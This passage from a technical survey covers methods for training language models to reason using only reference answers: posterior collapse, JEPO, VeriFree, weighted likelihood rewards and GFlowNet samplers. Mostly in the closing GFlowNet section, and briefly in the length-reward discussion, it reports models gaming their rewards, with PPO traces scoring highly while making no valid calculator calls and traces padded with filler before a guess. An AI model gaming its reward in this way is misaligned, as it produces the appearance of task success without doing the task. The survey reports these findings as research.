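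Training also does little to help a model recover once it ignores its reasoning. All its traces for a question earn the same score, so methods that compare traces within a group have no signal about which to favour. Hatamizadeh and colleagues subtract the score of a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts without any reasoning. The difference shows whether reasoning helps. But subtracting the copy's score doesn't change which traces training favours, because that score is the same for every trace in a group and cancels when the algorithm subtracts the group average.

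### Posterior collapse in earlier text models

Bowman and colleagues found this problem in 2016 in a variational autoencoder (VAE) for text. Such a model has an encoder, which turns a sentence into a random vector $z$, and a decoder, which rebuilds the sentence from $z$ one word at a time. The decoder ignored $z$ and became an ordinary language model. The encoder's posterior then matched the prior for every sentence, so the problem is called posterior collapse. The hope had been, as Kim and colleagues describe it, that $z$ would capture global properties such as topic while the decoder handled local ones such as grammar.

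Teacher forcing explains much of this. During training the decoder receives the correct earlier words as well as $z$, and those words often contain most of the information it needs to predict the next one. A strong enough decoder can model the data perfectly from those words alone. Kim and colleagues report a proof by Chen and colleagues that, for such a decoder, ignoring $z$ is a global optimum of the ELBO. *Learning to Drop Out* (2022) describes a "too powerful" decoder as one that receives too much information by a route other than $z$.

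A reasoning model can also predict the answer without using its reasoning, because it sees the question and teacher forcing supplies the earlier tokens of the reference answer. A short answer such as "30" has few earlier tokens to help. In a three-page proof, however, the model predicts nearly every token after seeing a long stretch of correct proof, so reasoning written beforehand may add little.

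*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* reports what looks like this effect. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters was trained on proofs, with the log-probability of the reference proof as its reward. Its average trace shrank from 474 tokens to about 9, including formatting. Its final score was −1.1124 per token, compared with −1.1127 for a model fine-tuned to write the proof with no reasoning. This is the second of the two cases above, in which the model writes practically the same (empty) reasoning every time.

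There is some disagreement about whether the KL term causes collapse in VAEs. *λ-VAE* (2026) points out that this term penalises both the information that $z$ carries and any mismatch between the overall distribution of $z$ and the prior, and that an optimiser cannot distinguish the two. But *Preventing Posterior Collapse with Levenshtein Variational Autoencoder* (2020) cites work by Lucas and colleagues in which collapsed local optima can arise even when training maximises the exact marginal likelihood, which has no KL term. *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* (He, Spokoyny and colleagues, 2019) attributes collapse to the approximate posterior lagging behind the true one during training, so that it supplies uninformative values of $z$ and the decoder learns to ignore them.

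### Remedies and their costs

KL annealing multiplies the KL term by a weight that rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the decoder can learn to use $z$ while there is little or no penalty for doing so. Training ends on the ordinary ELBO, so the final objective is still a lower bound, but a solution that ignores $z$ scores as well under it as it would have without annealing. *On Posterior Collapse and Encoder Feature Dispersion in Sequence VAEs* (2019) notes that annealing alone is not enough to prevent collapse in text models.

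Another remedy sets a minimum for the KL term. The best-known version, free bits, comes from *Improving Variational Inference with Inverse Autoregressive Flow* (2016). It replaces the KL divergence of each dimension of $z$ (or each group of dimensions) with

$$\max\big(\lambda,\ \mathrm{KL}_j\big)$$

so that pushing a divergence below $\lambda$ gains nothing. Someone has to choose $\lambda$, and too high a value is harmful. *Latent Variable Model for Multi-modal Translation* (2018) measured translation quality with BLEU, a score for overlap with reference translations. The score was 38.3 with no free bits, 38.4 with two or four, and 35.7 with eight. The sudden change at the threshold can also make optimisation harder, and *Variational Lossy Autoencoder* (2016) smooths it by adjusting the weight on the KL term gradually.

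*Preventing Posterior Collapse with delta-VAEs* (2019) restricts the posterior to distributions that cannot come too close to the prior, without changing the ELBO or the decoder. According to *A Batch Normalized Inference Network Keeps the KL Vanishing Away* (2020), which proposes a rival method, this restriction limits the model's performance.

A minimum KL suits reasoning models less well than VAEs with a fixed prior, because a reasoning model's prior is supposed to learn what the posterior proposes. Once the two-trace model always writes trace B, its prior and posterior are identical and the KL term is zero. The reasoning still matters, because substituting trace A would cut the probability of the reference answer from 0.9 to 0.1. With free bits, training would stop moving the prior towards the posterior before the two matched, and a hard minimum would keep them different permanently.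 *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) rejects free bits for a related reason. Its prior depends on the context, so training can reduce the divergence by moving the prior towards the posteriors, without removing information from $z$. A KL near zero is therefore only weak evidence that a reasoning model ignores its reasoning, although it is a warning sign in a VAE.

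Weakening the decoder addresses the cause more directly. Bowman and colleagues randomly removed words from the decoder's input, and others replaced the recurrent network with a convolutional one. *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) describes a trade-off in which a less flexible decoder uses $z$ more but reconstructs the text less well. That loss would matter a lot for a pretrained language model, which is used for its ability to continue text. Hiding some of the answer would not be enough if the model could still work it out from the question.

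He and colleagues update the posterior many times before each update of the model, for as long as the posterior lags. They report better likelihoods on held-out text and images than those of strong autoregressive models. The extra updates take time, though less than some of the more complicated remedies. Like annealing, this helps training avoid a bad local optimum, but it cannot break a tie between two models with equal likelihoods.

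When the reasoning is written out, a cruder remedy is to reward its length. In *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026), the traces of a model trained with GRPO shortened abruptly after about 70 steps as it began to guess. A reward that kept growing with length produced repetitive nonsense up to the maximum length, and accuracy collapsed. A reward for approaching a target length produced coherent but useless filler, followed by a guess. The third version, which rewards length only when the answer is correct, is more sensible but still rewards filler followed by a lucky guess.

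### Pretrained models start close to the inert solution

In *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, Altabaa and Lafferty (2026) argue that collapse is more severe for pretrained models. Their hidden variable $z$ is a vector of 64 numbers rather than a chain of reasoning. It is intended to represent the strategy for a problem, and $y$ is the whole worked solution. A prior, which they call a router, chooses $z$ from the question, and a generator writes the solution given the question and $z$. During training, a separate posterior infers $z$ from the finished solution.

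Their first argument is that the ELBO is under-specified, meaning that very different models attain its optimum. The optimum requires the model to match the distribution of solutions, and the posterior to match what that model implies about $z$. Neither condition requires $z$ to explain anything, so a generator that produces the same distribution of solutions for every $z$ can satisfy both perfectly.

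They make this precise by averaging the loss over the data. The reconstruction loss equals the uncertainty about $y$ given $x$, minus the information $z$ provides about $y$, plus a gap for any imperfection in the generator. The KL term equals that same information plus a gap for any imperfection in the prior. With a weight $\beta$ on the KL term, the total is

$$\mathcal L_\beta=H(Y\mid X)-(1-\beta)\,I(Y;Z\mid X)+G_{\text{generator}}+\beta\,G_{\text{prior}}$$

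where $H$ is the uncertainty, $I$ the information and each $G$ a non-negative gap. In the ordinary ELBO $\beta=1$, so the information term disappears. There is a reward for an informative $z$ only if $\beta$ is below 1.

Lowering $\beta$ makes the objective favour a model that uses its reasoning, but it does so by weakening the penalty for proposing traces the model rarely writes. In the two-trace example, with $\beta=0.1$ and the true posterior, the original model scores $-1.204-0.051=-1.255$, which beats the inert model's −1.715. But −1.255 is above the log-likelihood, so the objective is no longer a lower bound. A posterior that always proposed trace B would score even higher, at −0.336, although the model writes B only one time in ten. Altabaa and Lafferty add that the objective can favour encoding the wrong information in $z$, such as a solution's length or formatting, if that is more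 informative than its strategy.

Their second argument is that the generator starts as a copy of a model that already produces the right distribution of solutions, with $z$ inserted as one extra token. It only has to learn to ignore that token to reach an optimum of the ELBO. A VAE trained from scratch, by contrast, has to learn to generate text before it can do so well without $z$.

The remedy uses the original pretrained model, frozen, as a reference for what is predictable without $z$. One of their tasks is to add 3, 7, 2 and 8. A solution that works from left to right begins 3+7=10, 10+2=12, and one that works in pairs begins 3+7=10, 2+8=10. The strategy shows in the number after the first sum, and much of what follows can be predicted from the tokens already written. Their reconstruction term therefore gives more weight to tokens that surprise the frozen model:

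$$a_t=\frac{\alpha}{T}+(1-\alpha)\,w_t,\qquad w_t\propto\big(-\log p_{\text{frozen}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\big)^{\gamma}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens, $\alpha$ mixes in some uniform weight, and $\gamma$ controls how strongly the weight concentrates on surprising tokens. They then divide by the frozen model's average loss. A generator that ignores $z$ scores 1 on average, and a score of 0.8 would mean $z$ had reduced the weighted loss by a fifth.

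To test this, Altabaa and Lafferty built six kinds of problem, including sorting, base conversion and linear equations, each with three strategies. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on the solutions, then froze the models and trained the new parts on solutions sampled from them, without strategy labels. They measured the share of generated solutions that were valid. They also took the $z$ behind one solution, reused it on a different problem of the same kind and checked whether the strategy stayed the same. If $z$ had no effect, the strategies should match about one time in three, because the benchmark uses all three equally often.

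The frozen models' internal states contained information about the strategy, since simple classifiers could identify it from them. Training with the ELBO kept the solutions valid, but the KL term fell sharply and the strategies seldom carried over to new problems. The weighted objective also kept the solutions valid, and it made strategies carry over at both model sizes. This effect was weaker when the weights were reversed to emphasise the tokens the frozen model already predicted well. Across all the methods, strategies transferred better when the weighted loss was lower. The same region of values in the learned vectors could stand for different strategies in different tasks, so the vectors did not form a universal code.

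Further runs, on base models trained from random weights, compared KL weights of 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The ordinary objective did poorly at all three, while the weighted objective worked once the KL weight was low enough. This result fits a little awkwardly with the theory, under which any weight below 1 rewards information. But the theory describes the best solution over all the data, and Altabaa and Lafferty acknowledge that they have not connected it to what happens during training. They also leave open whether the method extends beyond synthetic tasks.

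The experiments are good evidence that the ELBO doesn't make a pretrained model use a hidden variable it can do without. The generator doesn't need the variable in these tasks because it writes out all the working as part of $y$, which a model that has to give only the answer can't do.

### When ignoring the reasoning costs accuracy

The proof that ignoring $z$ is optimal applies only to a decoder that can match the data without it. If the two-trace model can give the correct answer a probability of at most 0.18 by answering directly, but 0.9 by writing trace B, then a model that has learned to write B has a log-likelihood of −0.105, against −1.715 for one that ignores its trace. Every bound discussed so far ranks the model that writes B higher. Collapse would then be a failure of training, and remedies such as annealing could help the model reach the better solution.

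Many reasoning tasks are like this for computational reasons. A multiplication problem has only one correct answer, so in Altabaa and Lafferty's formula $z$ has no uncertainty about $y$ to remove. But a network with a fixed number of layers may not be able to compute the product before it has to write the first digit. Intermediate steps give it more computation, and the benefit appears as a smaller generator gap.

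Results on short mathematics answers support this reply. When *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* used the same reward on the MATH benchmark, the Llama model's traces shortened at first, then recovered to about 299 tokens, close to their original 327. The model solved 43% of the problems, compared with 14% for a version fine-tuned to answer without reasoning. One suggested explanation for the difference from proofs is that a long answer gives the model time to reason internally while writing it. Another is that useful long traces are slower to learn. A result from Tang and colleagues gives the second explanation some support, because their model eventually beat direct training on long answers after roughly ten times as much training. The collapse on proofs may therefore not be the best solution even for proofs.

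A large gain in accuracy shows that having a trace helps, but intervention tests are needed to establish that the content of the trace determines the answer.

### What the method has to assume

We can therefore expect training on answers alone to produce reasoning that affects the answer only if three conditions hold. The first is that the task needs intermediate steps, meaning that the particular model being trained predicts the answer better with reasoning than from the question and the earlier answer tokens alone. This depends on the model as much as on the task. A small network may need steps for a sum that a larger network can do in a single pass, and training then puts no pressure on the larger network to use its reasoning.

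The posterior must be able to represent useful steps and give them some probability, because drawing more samples won't help if it never produces a useful trace. A single Gaussian has only one peak, so if two different lines of reasoning lead to the answer, it must either fit one of them or spread its probability over the space between them. When reasoning is sampled from the prior instead, the prior must sometimes produce a useful trace.

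Finally, the prior must be able to learn those steps from the question alone. If the task is to factor 8,051, a posterior given the answer, 83 × 97, can propose dividing by 83 at once, and the rest of the trace will be short and valid. A model given only 8,051 has no reason to start with 83. It needs to learn a search, such as noticing that 8,051 is $90^2-7^2$, but a posterior given the answer has little reason to include one in its trace.

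## Experiments that score the reference answer after the model's own reasoning

A model that writes its traces without seeing the answer meets the last of these conditions automatically, because training rewards only traces it produced from the question alone. But it has to find useful traces without help from the answer. In one family of methods that accepts this limitation, the model samples written traces from its prior, a program appends the reference answer to each, and training uses the probability of that answer as its signal. These methods use no answer-conditioned posterior and don't check the model's own answers.

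### How JEPO updates a model

Tang and colleagues call their algorithm JEPO (Jensen's Evidence lower bound Policy Optimization). For each question the model samples $n$ traces, usually four, and ends each with the phrase "the final answer is". The training program puts the reference answer after that phrase and computes $\log p(y\mid x,z_i)$ by teacher forcing. It then changes the parameters in the direction that raises the Jensen bound. By the product rule, this direction has two parts:

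$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p(z\mid x)}\big[\log p(y\mid x,z)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p(z\mid x)}\big[\underbrace{\log p(y\mid x,z)\,\nabla\log p(z\mid x)}_{\text{trace term}}+\underbrace{\nabla\log p(y\mid x,z)}_{\text{answer term}}\big]$$

The trace term is REINFORCE with the answer's log-probability as the reward. The answer term is ordinary supervised training on the reference answer, with the trace as part of the input. If the traces were empty, only the answer term would remain, and the method would reduce to supervised fine-tuning (training the model to give the reference answer straight after the question).

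Log-probabilities are never positive, so the raw trace term pushes down every sampled trace, some harder than others. To reduce the resulting noise, Tang and colleagues subtract a leave-one-out baseline, the average score of the other traces in the group:

$$A_i=\log p(y\mid x,z_i)-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\log p(y\mid x,z_j)$$

Subtracting the mean score of the other traces leaves the expected gradient unchanged because those traces are independent of $z_i$. In the two-trace example, suppose the model samples trace A three times and trace B once. A scores −2.303 and B scores −0.105, so B's advantage is 2.197 and each A's is −0.732.

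The multi-sample variant averages the probabilities inside the logarithm. Writing $p_i$ for $p(y\mid x,z_i)$, its update is

$$\sum_{i=1}^n\Big(\log\frac1n\sum_{j}p_j-\log\frac1{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}p_j\Big)\nabla\log p(z_i\mid x)\;+\;\nabla\log\frac1n\sum_{i}p_i$$

The reward for each trace is now the amount by which including it raises the group's score. In the same group of four, B's reward is 1.099 and each A's is −0.201. The answer term also becomes an average over the traces weighted by $p_i/\sum_j p_j$, so B has a weight of 0.75 and each A has 0.083, whereas the single-sample version gives every trace 0.25. The model therefore learns to give the answer mainly after the trace that already supports it.

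The practical algorithm differs somewhat from these formulas. Tang and colleagues divide the advantages by their standard deviation, clip them to between −1 and 1, penalise responses that omit the required phrase, and discourage drift from the starting model. They also multiply the answer term by an adjustable weight. The result is a reweighted version of the bound's gradient.

### Tests on short answers, mixed data and proofs

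The first experiment used MATH, a collection of competition problems with short answers, split into 7,500 for training and 2,500 for testing. The baseline was reinforcement learning with a reward from SymPy, an algebra program that recognises many equivalent expressions. SymPy also graded the test answers, which favoured the baseline. The models were the 8 and 70 billion parameter versions of Llama 3.1, first given supervised fine-tuning on the training set.

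The baseline scored higher on the training questions, but multi-sample JEPO matched it on the test questions. Tang and colleagues suspect the baseline overfitted. Single-sample JEPO did noticeably worse in training than multi-sample JEPO, although both used four traces per question. With the 70-billion-parameter model, JEPO reached about 70% on the test set, modestly above the baseline, with roughly the same compute.

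The second test used about 22,000 problems from the Numina collection. SymPy could not check at least 40% of the reference answers, such as "for all real $x$, $x^2+(a-1)x+1\ge0$", which a correct response could express in many ways. Tang and colleagues therefore graded the 70-billion-parameter models twice, once with SymPy alone and once with a language model that rechecked the answers SymPy had rejected. On the SymPy score, the checked baseline improved slightly faster. On the more lenient score, JEPO improved faster and finished slightly higher, especially on the problems SymPy could not check. A hybrid method used the SymPy reward if any of the four attempts earned it, and JEPO's update otherwise. It did about as well as the better method on each score.

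The third test used about 58,000 cleaned-up proofs, for which there was no checker. The baseline was supervised fine-tuning on the proofs. At both model sizes, JEPO assigned higher probability to unseen proofs than the baseline did after the same number of passes through the data, and this probability also levelled off at a higher value. Each pass takes much more computation with JEPO because the model has to write four traces for every proof. Tang and colleagues did not grade proofs written by the models, so the test does not show whether JEPO helps them prove more theorems.

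The best weight on the answer term was between 0 and 0.01 on MATH, because a larger weight encouraged the model to memorise the answer whatever the trace contained. On proofs, a weight near 1 was important, and removing the term made the model level off at a worse value. Tang and colleagues suggest that a trace for a short-answer problem leads almost all the way to the answer, while a trace for a proof is more like an outline that the model still has to learn to expand. Much of what a model learns when JEPO trains it on proofs may therefore be ordinary proof-writing.

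### LaTRO, the earlier version

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Hidden Reasoners*, had already combined the log-probability reward with a leave-one-out baseline in a method called LaTRO. Their reward includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model, $p_0$:

$$r(z)=\log p(y\mid x,z)-\beta\log\frac{p(z\mid x)}{p_0(z\mid x)}$$

In ELBO terms, the starting model is the prior and the model being trained serves as $q$, although it never sees the answer. Tang and colleagues prove that with $\beta=1$ this objective is a lower bound for a hybrid system in which the starting model writes the trace and the trained model answers. In actual use, the trained model would write both, so the bound is for a different system. The experiments also used much smaller penalties, with $\beta$ at 0.05 or 0.25.

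Chen and colleagues tested LaTRO on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They compared it with fine-tuning on the dataset's worked solutions, which LaTRO did not use. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the model always picks its most likely next token.

| Model | Before training | Fine-tuned on worked solutions | LaTRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 72.9 | 75.8 | 87.6 |
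| Mistral-7B | 47.8 | 57.2 | 67.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.8 | 73.2 | 80.1 |

LaTRO outperformed training on reasoning annotations for all three models, by 9.6 points on average. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, it gained only about one point over the starting models, which Chen and colleagues attribute to their already being good at the task. They did not compare LaTRO with checked rewards. They also chose the version of each trained model that scored best on the test set, so the gains over the starting models are probably somewhat inflated.

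### Rewarding the probability itself

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, removed the logarithm. Their method, VeriFree, rewards a trace with $p(y\mid x,z)$. If only the exact reference answer counts as correct, this is the trace's expected score under a right-or-wrong checker. VeriFree therefore has the same objective as checked reinforcement learning, but its gradient is less noisy because it uses the probability of success directly instead of sampling an answer to see whether it is right. The update is

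$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p(z\mid x)}\Big[p(y\mid x,z)\,\big(\nabla\log p(z\mid x)+\nabla\log p(y\mid x,z)\big)\Big]$$

The probability now multiplies the answer term as well. Zhou and colleagues illustrate why this might matter with a trace that ends "a total of 7 apples" when the reference answer is 6. LaTRO and single-sample JEPO would train the model with full weight to output 6 after that trace, which would teach it to disregard what it has just written. VeriFree would give this example very little weight, because 6 is improbable after that trace. Multi-sample JEPO avoids the problem only if the group contains a better trace. Its weights always add up to one, so if all four traces end in 7, the model still learns to output 6 after them.

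Joining a reference answer to a model's trace can also produce a token sequence the model would not have written, because the tokenizer may merge the last character of the trace with the first character of the answer. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by ending each trace just before the closing bracket of the tag that introduces the answer. When they split the text after the bracket instead, training became unstable.

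They trained Qwen3 base models on about 61,000 questions from many subjects, all with answers shorter than seven tokens. The main baseline used a separate 1.5-billion-parameter language model to judge answers. The results below are for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subject categories.

| Model size | Before training | Model-checked reward | VeriFree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 33.3 | 47.0 | 46.9 |
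| 4 billion | 47.2 | 63.0 | 63.5 |
| 8 billion | 59.8 | 65.9 | 67.2 |

VeriFree scores close to the checked baseline without needing a second model in memory. It also improved mathematics scores after Zhou and colleagues removed all mathematics from the training data.

Zhou and colleagues say that log-probability methods consistently do worse than checked rewards. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* reran the comparison and found that which does better depends on how the model generates text. The table shows its results for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. "Greedy" means the model always picks the most likely token, and "sampled" means it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities.

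| Training signal | MATH, greedy (%) | MATH, sampled (%) | Proofs, log-probability per token | Trace length on proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 17.1 | 10.8 | −1.287 | 474 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, no trace | 14.4 | 10.0 | −1.113 | none |
| Checked answer | 42.7 | 41.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Probability (VeriFree) | 44.2 | 41.4 | −1.286 | 470 |
| Average token probability | 44.0 | 38.4 | −1.116 | 9 |
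| Log-probability | 43.3 | 34.7 | −1.112 | 9 |

With greedy generation, all the rewards perform about equally well on MATH. With sampling, the log-probability reward does worse than the others. This reward heavily penalizes a near-zero probability on the reference answer, so the model keeps some probability on every plausible answer and sometimes samples a wrong one. The paper found no strong difference between JEPO and the plain log-probability reward with greedy generation, and concluded that JEPO's extra complexity was unjustified in this setting.

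### Correct answers in different words

If the reference answer is 8/5, a trace that leads the model to write 1.6 gets little credit from any of these rewards. Checked reinforcement learning avoids this problem if its checker treats the two as equal. A likelihood method would have to add up the probabilities of all acceptable answers, and Tang and colleagues concede that listing them takes a lot of work and may be impossible. They recommend checked rewards wherever a good checker exists.

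Zhou and colleagues measured how much this lowers accuracy on mathematics. They used a trained model to generate alternative forms of the reference answers, kept those that a checker accepted, and trained VeriFree on the enlarged set, which improved accuracy only slightly. Short mathematical answers have relatively few common forms, though, so the result is weak evidence about essays or medical advice. The answer term may also help here, since it teaches the model the reference answers' usual format.

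Probability rewards should be compared with actual checkers, which also make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on noisy rewards, covers RLPR, a method that rewards the average probability of the reference answer's tokens. On general questions, this reward was higher for a response that people had marked correct than for one they had marked wrong about 90% of the time, compared with 69% for a model-based checker and 61% for a rule-based one. But the review also finds that probability rewards give too little credit to correct paraphrases, and it warns that the same method gets different scores in different papers depending on who or what grades the answers.

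### Long answers and easy tokens

A 400-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.9 has a total probability of about $5\times10^{-19}$. This is why, in the table above, VeriFree learned nothing from proofs. Averaging the token probabilities or adding their logarithms avoids such tiny numbers, but then the easy tokens can outweigh the few that depend on the reasoning.

Suppose an answer has 400 tokens, one of which is crucial. A good trace raises the crucial token's probability from 0.1 to 0.6 but lowers the probability of each of the other 399 from 0.99 to 0.985. The sum of log-probabilities gains 1.79 from the crucial token and loses 2.02 from the rest, so the good trace scores worse than no trace. If the score is the average token probability instead, the loss is about four times the gain.

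Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Native Reasoning Models*, treat the choice of reward as a choice of how to combine token probabilities. Let $c_i$ be the probability of the answer's $i$-th token after the trace, and $c_{i,\text{base}}$ its probability after an empty trace. Their most successful reward overall is a weighted sum:

$$R(z)=\sum_i w_i\,c_i,\qquad w_i\propto-\log c_{i,\text{base}}$$

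In the example, the crucial token now has a weight of 2.303 and each easy token 0.01. The good trace gains 1.15 and loses 0.02. A simpler alternative is the geometric mean, under which one very unlikely token greatly lowers the whole reward.

Wang and colleagues trained three base models on about 200,000 examples from Tulu 3, an instruction-following dataset whose reference answers average 416 tokens. They reimplemented the earlier rewards with the same stabilising measures they used for their own. The table shows average scores over nine benchmarks in reasoning, knowledge, mathematics, programming and instruction-following.

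| Method | Llama 3B | Mistral 7B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 36.4 | 40.0 | 46.0 |
| Log-probability (single-sample JEPO) | 34.1 | 37.6 | 49.0 |
| Probability (VeriFree) | 35.2 | 45.1 | 48.1 |
| Average token probability (RLPR) | 35.7 | 43.7 | 50.8 |
| Geometric mean | 37.3 | 47.0 | 54.9 |
| Weighted sum | 39.9 | 46.3 | 56.2 |

The published averages for the Llama models are about two points higher than the means of the nine scores, but the ranking is the same either way. On GSM8K, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 76.0 with the weighted sum, 65.0 with RLPR and 29.0 with supervised fine-tuning. RLPR's traces became short and repetitive during training, while the new methods' traces stayed long and varied.

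These results have two limitations. First, Wang and colleagues did not include a checked-reward baseline. Second, they describe the data as free of expert reasoning traces, but more than a third of the examples come from mathematics collections, where the reference answer is typically a worked solution. Although the model generates its own trace before the answer, the answer term also trains it on the reasoning written in these solutions. The method is therefore further from answer-only training than VeriFree, whose reference answers are only a few tokens long.

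Simpler ways of keeping traces long have been less successful. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* found that shorter traces went with higher log-probabilities at the start of training, which would explain why the traces shrink. Penalising short traces, or drift from the starting model, kept the traces long but made performance worse. A warm start, in which the model was first trained to give reference answers after its own traces, also kept their length stable, but performance only matched supervised fine-tuning.

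### Questions without a useful trace

A log-probability reward ranks the sampled traces even when none of them leads to the reference answer, and *GeneralThinker* (2026) uses it to get a more detailed signal than a binary checker provides. But when all the traces are useless, the ranking may reflect only their length or wording. JEPO's division by the standard deviation makes this worse, because it enlarges small differences in reward and shrinks large ones.

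Wang and colleagues require a trace to beat an empty one. Their program replaces each reward with

$$R'(z)=\max\big(0,\;R(z)-R(\text{empty trace})\big)$$

before comparing the traces in a group. Subtraction alone would cancel out, as explained earlier, but the cut-off at zero makes all unhelpful traces equal. If every trace in the group is unhelpful, the trace term vanishes and the model learns only from the answer term. This prevents training on noise, but it doesn't help the model find a better trace. VeriFree reaches a similar result by another route, since both of its terms are close to zero when the reference answer is improbable after every trace.

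### Ordinary text as a source of answers

Any text can serve as outcome data, with the text so far as the question and the next token as the answer. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) trains a model to reason before predicting that token, with a reward of 1 if the prediction matches the text and 0 otherwise. A model that predicts "large" where the text has "big" gets a reward of 0.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues use log-probabilities instead. Their method, RLP, applies the comparison described earlier, with a copy of the model, $\bar p$, that writes no trace, to the actual next token $x_t$:

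$$r(z)=\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t},z)-\log\bar p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

A model that gave "big" a high probability but "large" a higher one would still earn credit. Unlike JEPO, RLP has no answer term and updates only the probabilities of the trace's tokens, so a gain can't come from directly training the model on the text it predicts.

The method takes a lot of compute. In the preferred configuration, the model writes 16 traces of up to 2,048 tokens each, or as many as 32,768 tokens, to learn from a single token of text. The experiments apply the reward to only one randomly chosen token per document. To test whether ordinary pretraining would make better use of the compute, Hatamizadeh and colleagues compared RLP on 170 million tokens of a reasoning dataset with next-token training on 6 billion tokens, which took about the same compute. The Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 43.4% on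 mathematics and science benchmarks after RLP and 38.0% after next-token training, up from 34.2% before either. With the same amount of web data in place of the reasoning dataset, RLP reached 42.1%, so the text did not have to come from a reasoning dataset.

With equal compute and the same number of rewarded tokens, RLP averaged 42.9%, compared with 35.7% for the older match-or-nothing reward of *Reinforcement Pre-Training*.

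The advantage shrinks once the models receive further training. A 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model's score rose from 42.8% to 61.3% after RLP on 250 million tokens, compared with the 19.8 trillion it had already processed. Such a large gain from so little text probably reflects abilities the model already had but was not using. After both versions went through the same supervised fine-tuning and checked reinforcement learning, the scores were 68.1% with RLP and 65.3% without it. On the science benchmarks, the RLP model scored higher with greedy generation (64.5% against 58.9%) but slightly lower when the evaluation averaged over sampled answers (64.8% against 66.9%).

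## Experiments that sample reasoning with the answer in view

A model that rarely reaches the reference answer may need many attempts to find a useful trace from the question alone. Showing it the answer can shorten this search. Suppose the question asks for the integral of $xe^x$ and the reference answer is $xe^x-e^x+C$. Differentiating the answer uses the product rule, which suggests integration by parts, a method that also works for someone who has only the question. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* that seeing the answer also helps the model write traces that lead to the reference wording.

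Sampling traces with the answer in view can also reduce the variance of the marginal likelihood estimate. In the two-trace example, a trace drawn from the true posterior has an importance weight of $0.09/0.5=0.18$, whether it is trace A or trace B, so one trace gives the marginal likelihood exactly. A trace drawn from the prior gives an estimate of 0.1 or 0.9. In *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, Zhou and colleagues prove that the true posterior minimises the variance of the importance-weighted estimate.

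Showing the model the answer creates the benefits but also two risks, answer leakage and rationalisation, and the reconstruction term rewards both. In the earlier example of factoring 8,051, a model that has the answer can leak it by writing "the factors are 83 and 97". If it instead starts by dividing by 83, the trace is a rationalisation, an argument built backwards from a known conclusion.

### From hints to posterior samplers

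STaR, which Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022, starts from a few worked examples in the prompt. The model attempts each training question, and the program keeps the traces that reach the correct answer. For each question the model got wrong, the program supplies the correct answer as a hint, and the model writes a new trace. The program then removes the hint and trains the model on the trace as if the model had written it unaided. The procedure does not measure how likely the model was to write the trace without the hint. Hu and colleagues add that fine-tuning on successful traces does not guarantee diversity.

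TRICE, the method in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023), stores one trace per training question and uses the hint only to write the initial trace. At each update, the model writes a new trace from the question alone. The new trace replaces the stored one only if it reaches the reference answer. The model then trains on the stored trace.

This is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of procedures that move from one sample to the next by a random rule, chosen so that in the long run they visit each possibility in proportion to its probability. The standard rule compares the target probability of the new trace $\tilde z$ with that of the stored trace $z$, after dividing each by the probability of proposing it. Let $c$ be 1 for a trace that reaches the reference answer and 0 for one that does not. If the stored trace is correct, the probability of accepting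 the new one is

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{p(\tilde z\mid x)\,c(\tilde z)\,/\,p(\tilde z\mid x)}{p(z\mid x)\,c(z)\,/\,p(z\mid x)}\right)=c(\tilde z)$$

The prior probabilities cancel, so the program only has to check the answer.

A hinted trace therefore lasts only until the model first succeeds without a hint, which may take a few updates on an easy question. On a question with a success rate of one in a thousand, the model keeps training on the hinted trace for an average of a thousand proposals. Any rationalisations last longest on the hard questions, where the model most needed a hint. More generally, the TRICE paper states that the gradient has low bias if the stored traces are replaced quickly compared with how fast the model changes.

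Hu and colleagues instead train a sampler for the posterior, using the objective of a generative flow network, or GFlowNet. A GFlowNet learns to produce every output with probability proportional to its reward, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the output with the highest reward. Setting the reward to $p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,z)$ makes the target the true posterior, and training doesn't require computing the intractable denominator. The training loss compares versions of a trace cut off at two different points, and penalises the sampler unless it produces them in the ratio of their rewards. The loss can reach zero for all traces at once, so training can use traces from any source, including old ones.

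They tested this on sums and differences of several integers, using GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. The model could call a calculator that handled only two numbers at a time, so it had to plan the order of operations. Training used 1,000 questions with answers, plus 50 worked demonstrations. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers (not in training) |
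|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on calculator sequences | 72.1 | 19.6 | 12.8 |
| PPO, a reward-maximising algorithm | 30.6 | 13.7 | 5.6 |
| GFlowNet | 95.2 | 75.4 | 40.7 |

The traces from PPO earned high rewards but contained no valid calls to the calculator. The language model that computed the reward did not distinguish good traces from bad ones, and PPO exploited this. Training to match the whole distribution was less sensitive to this flaw.

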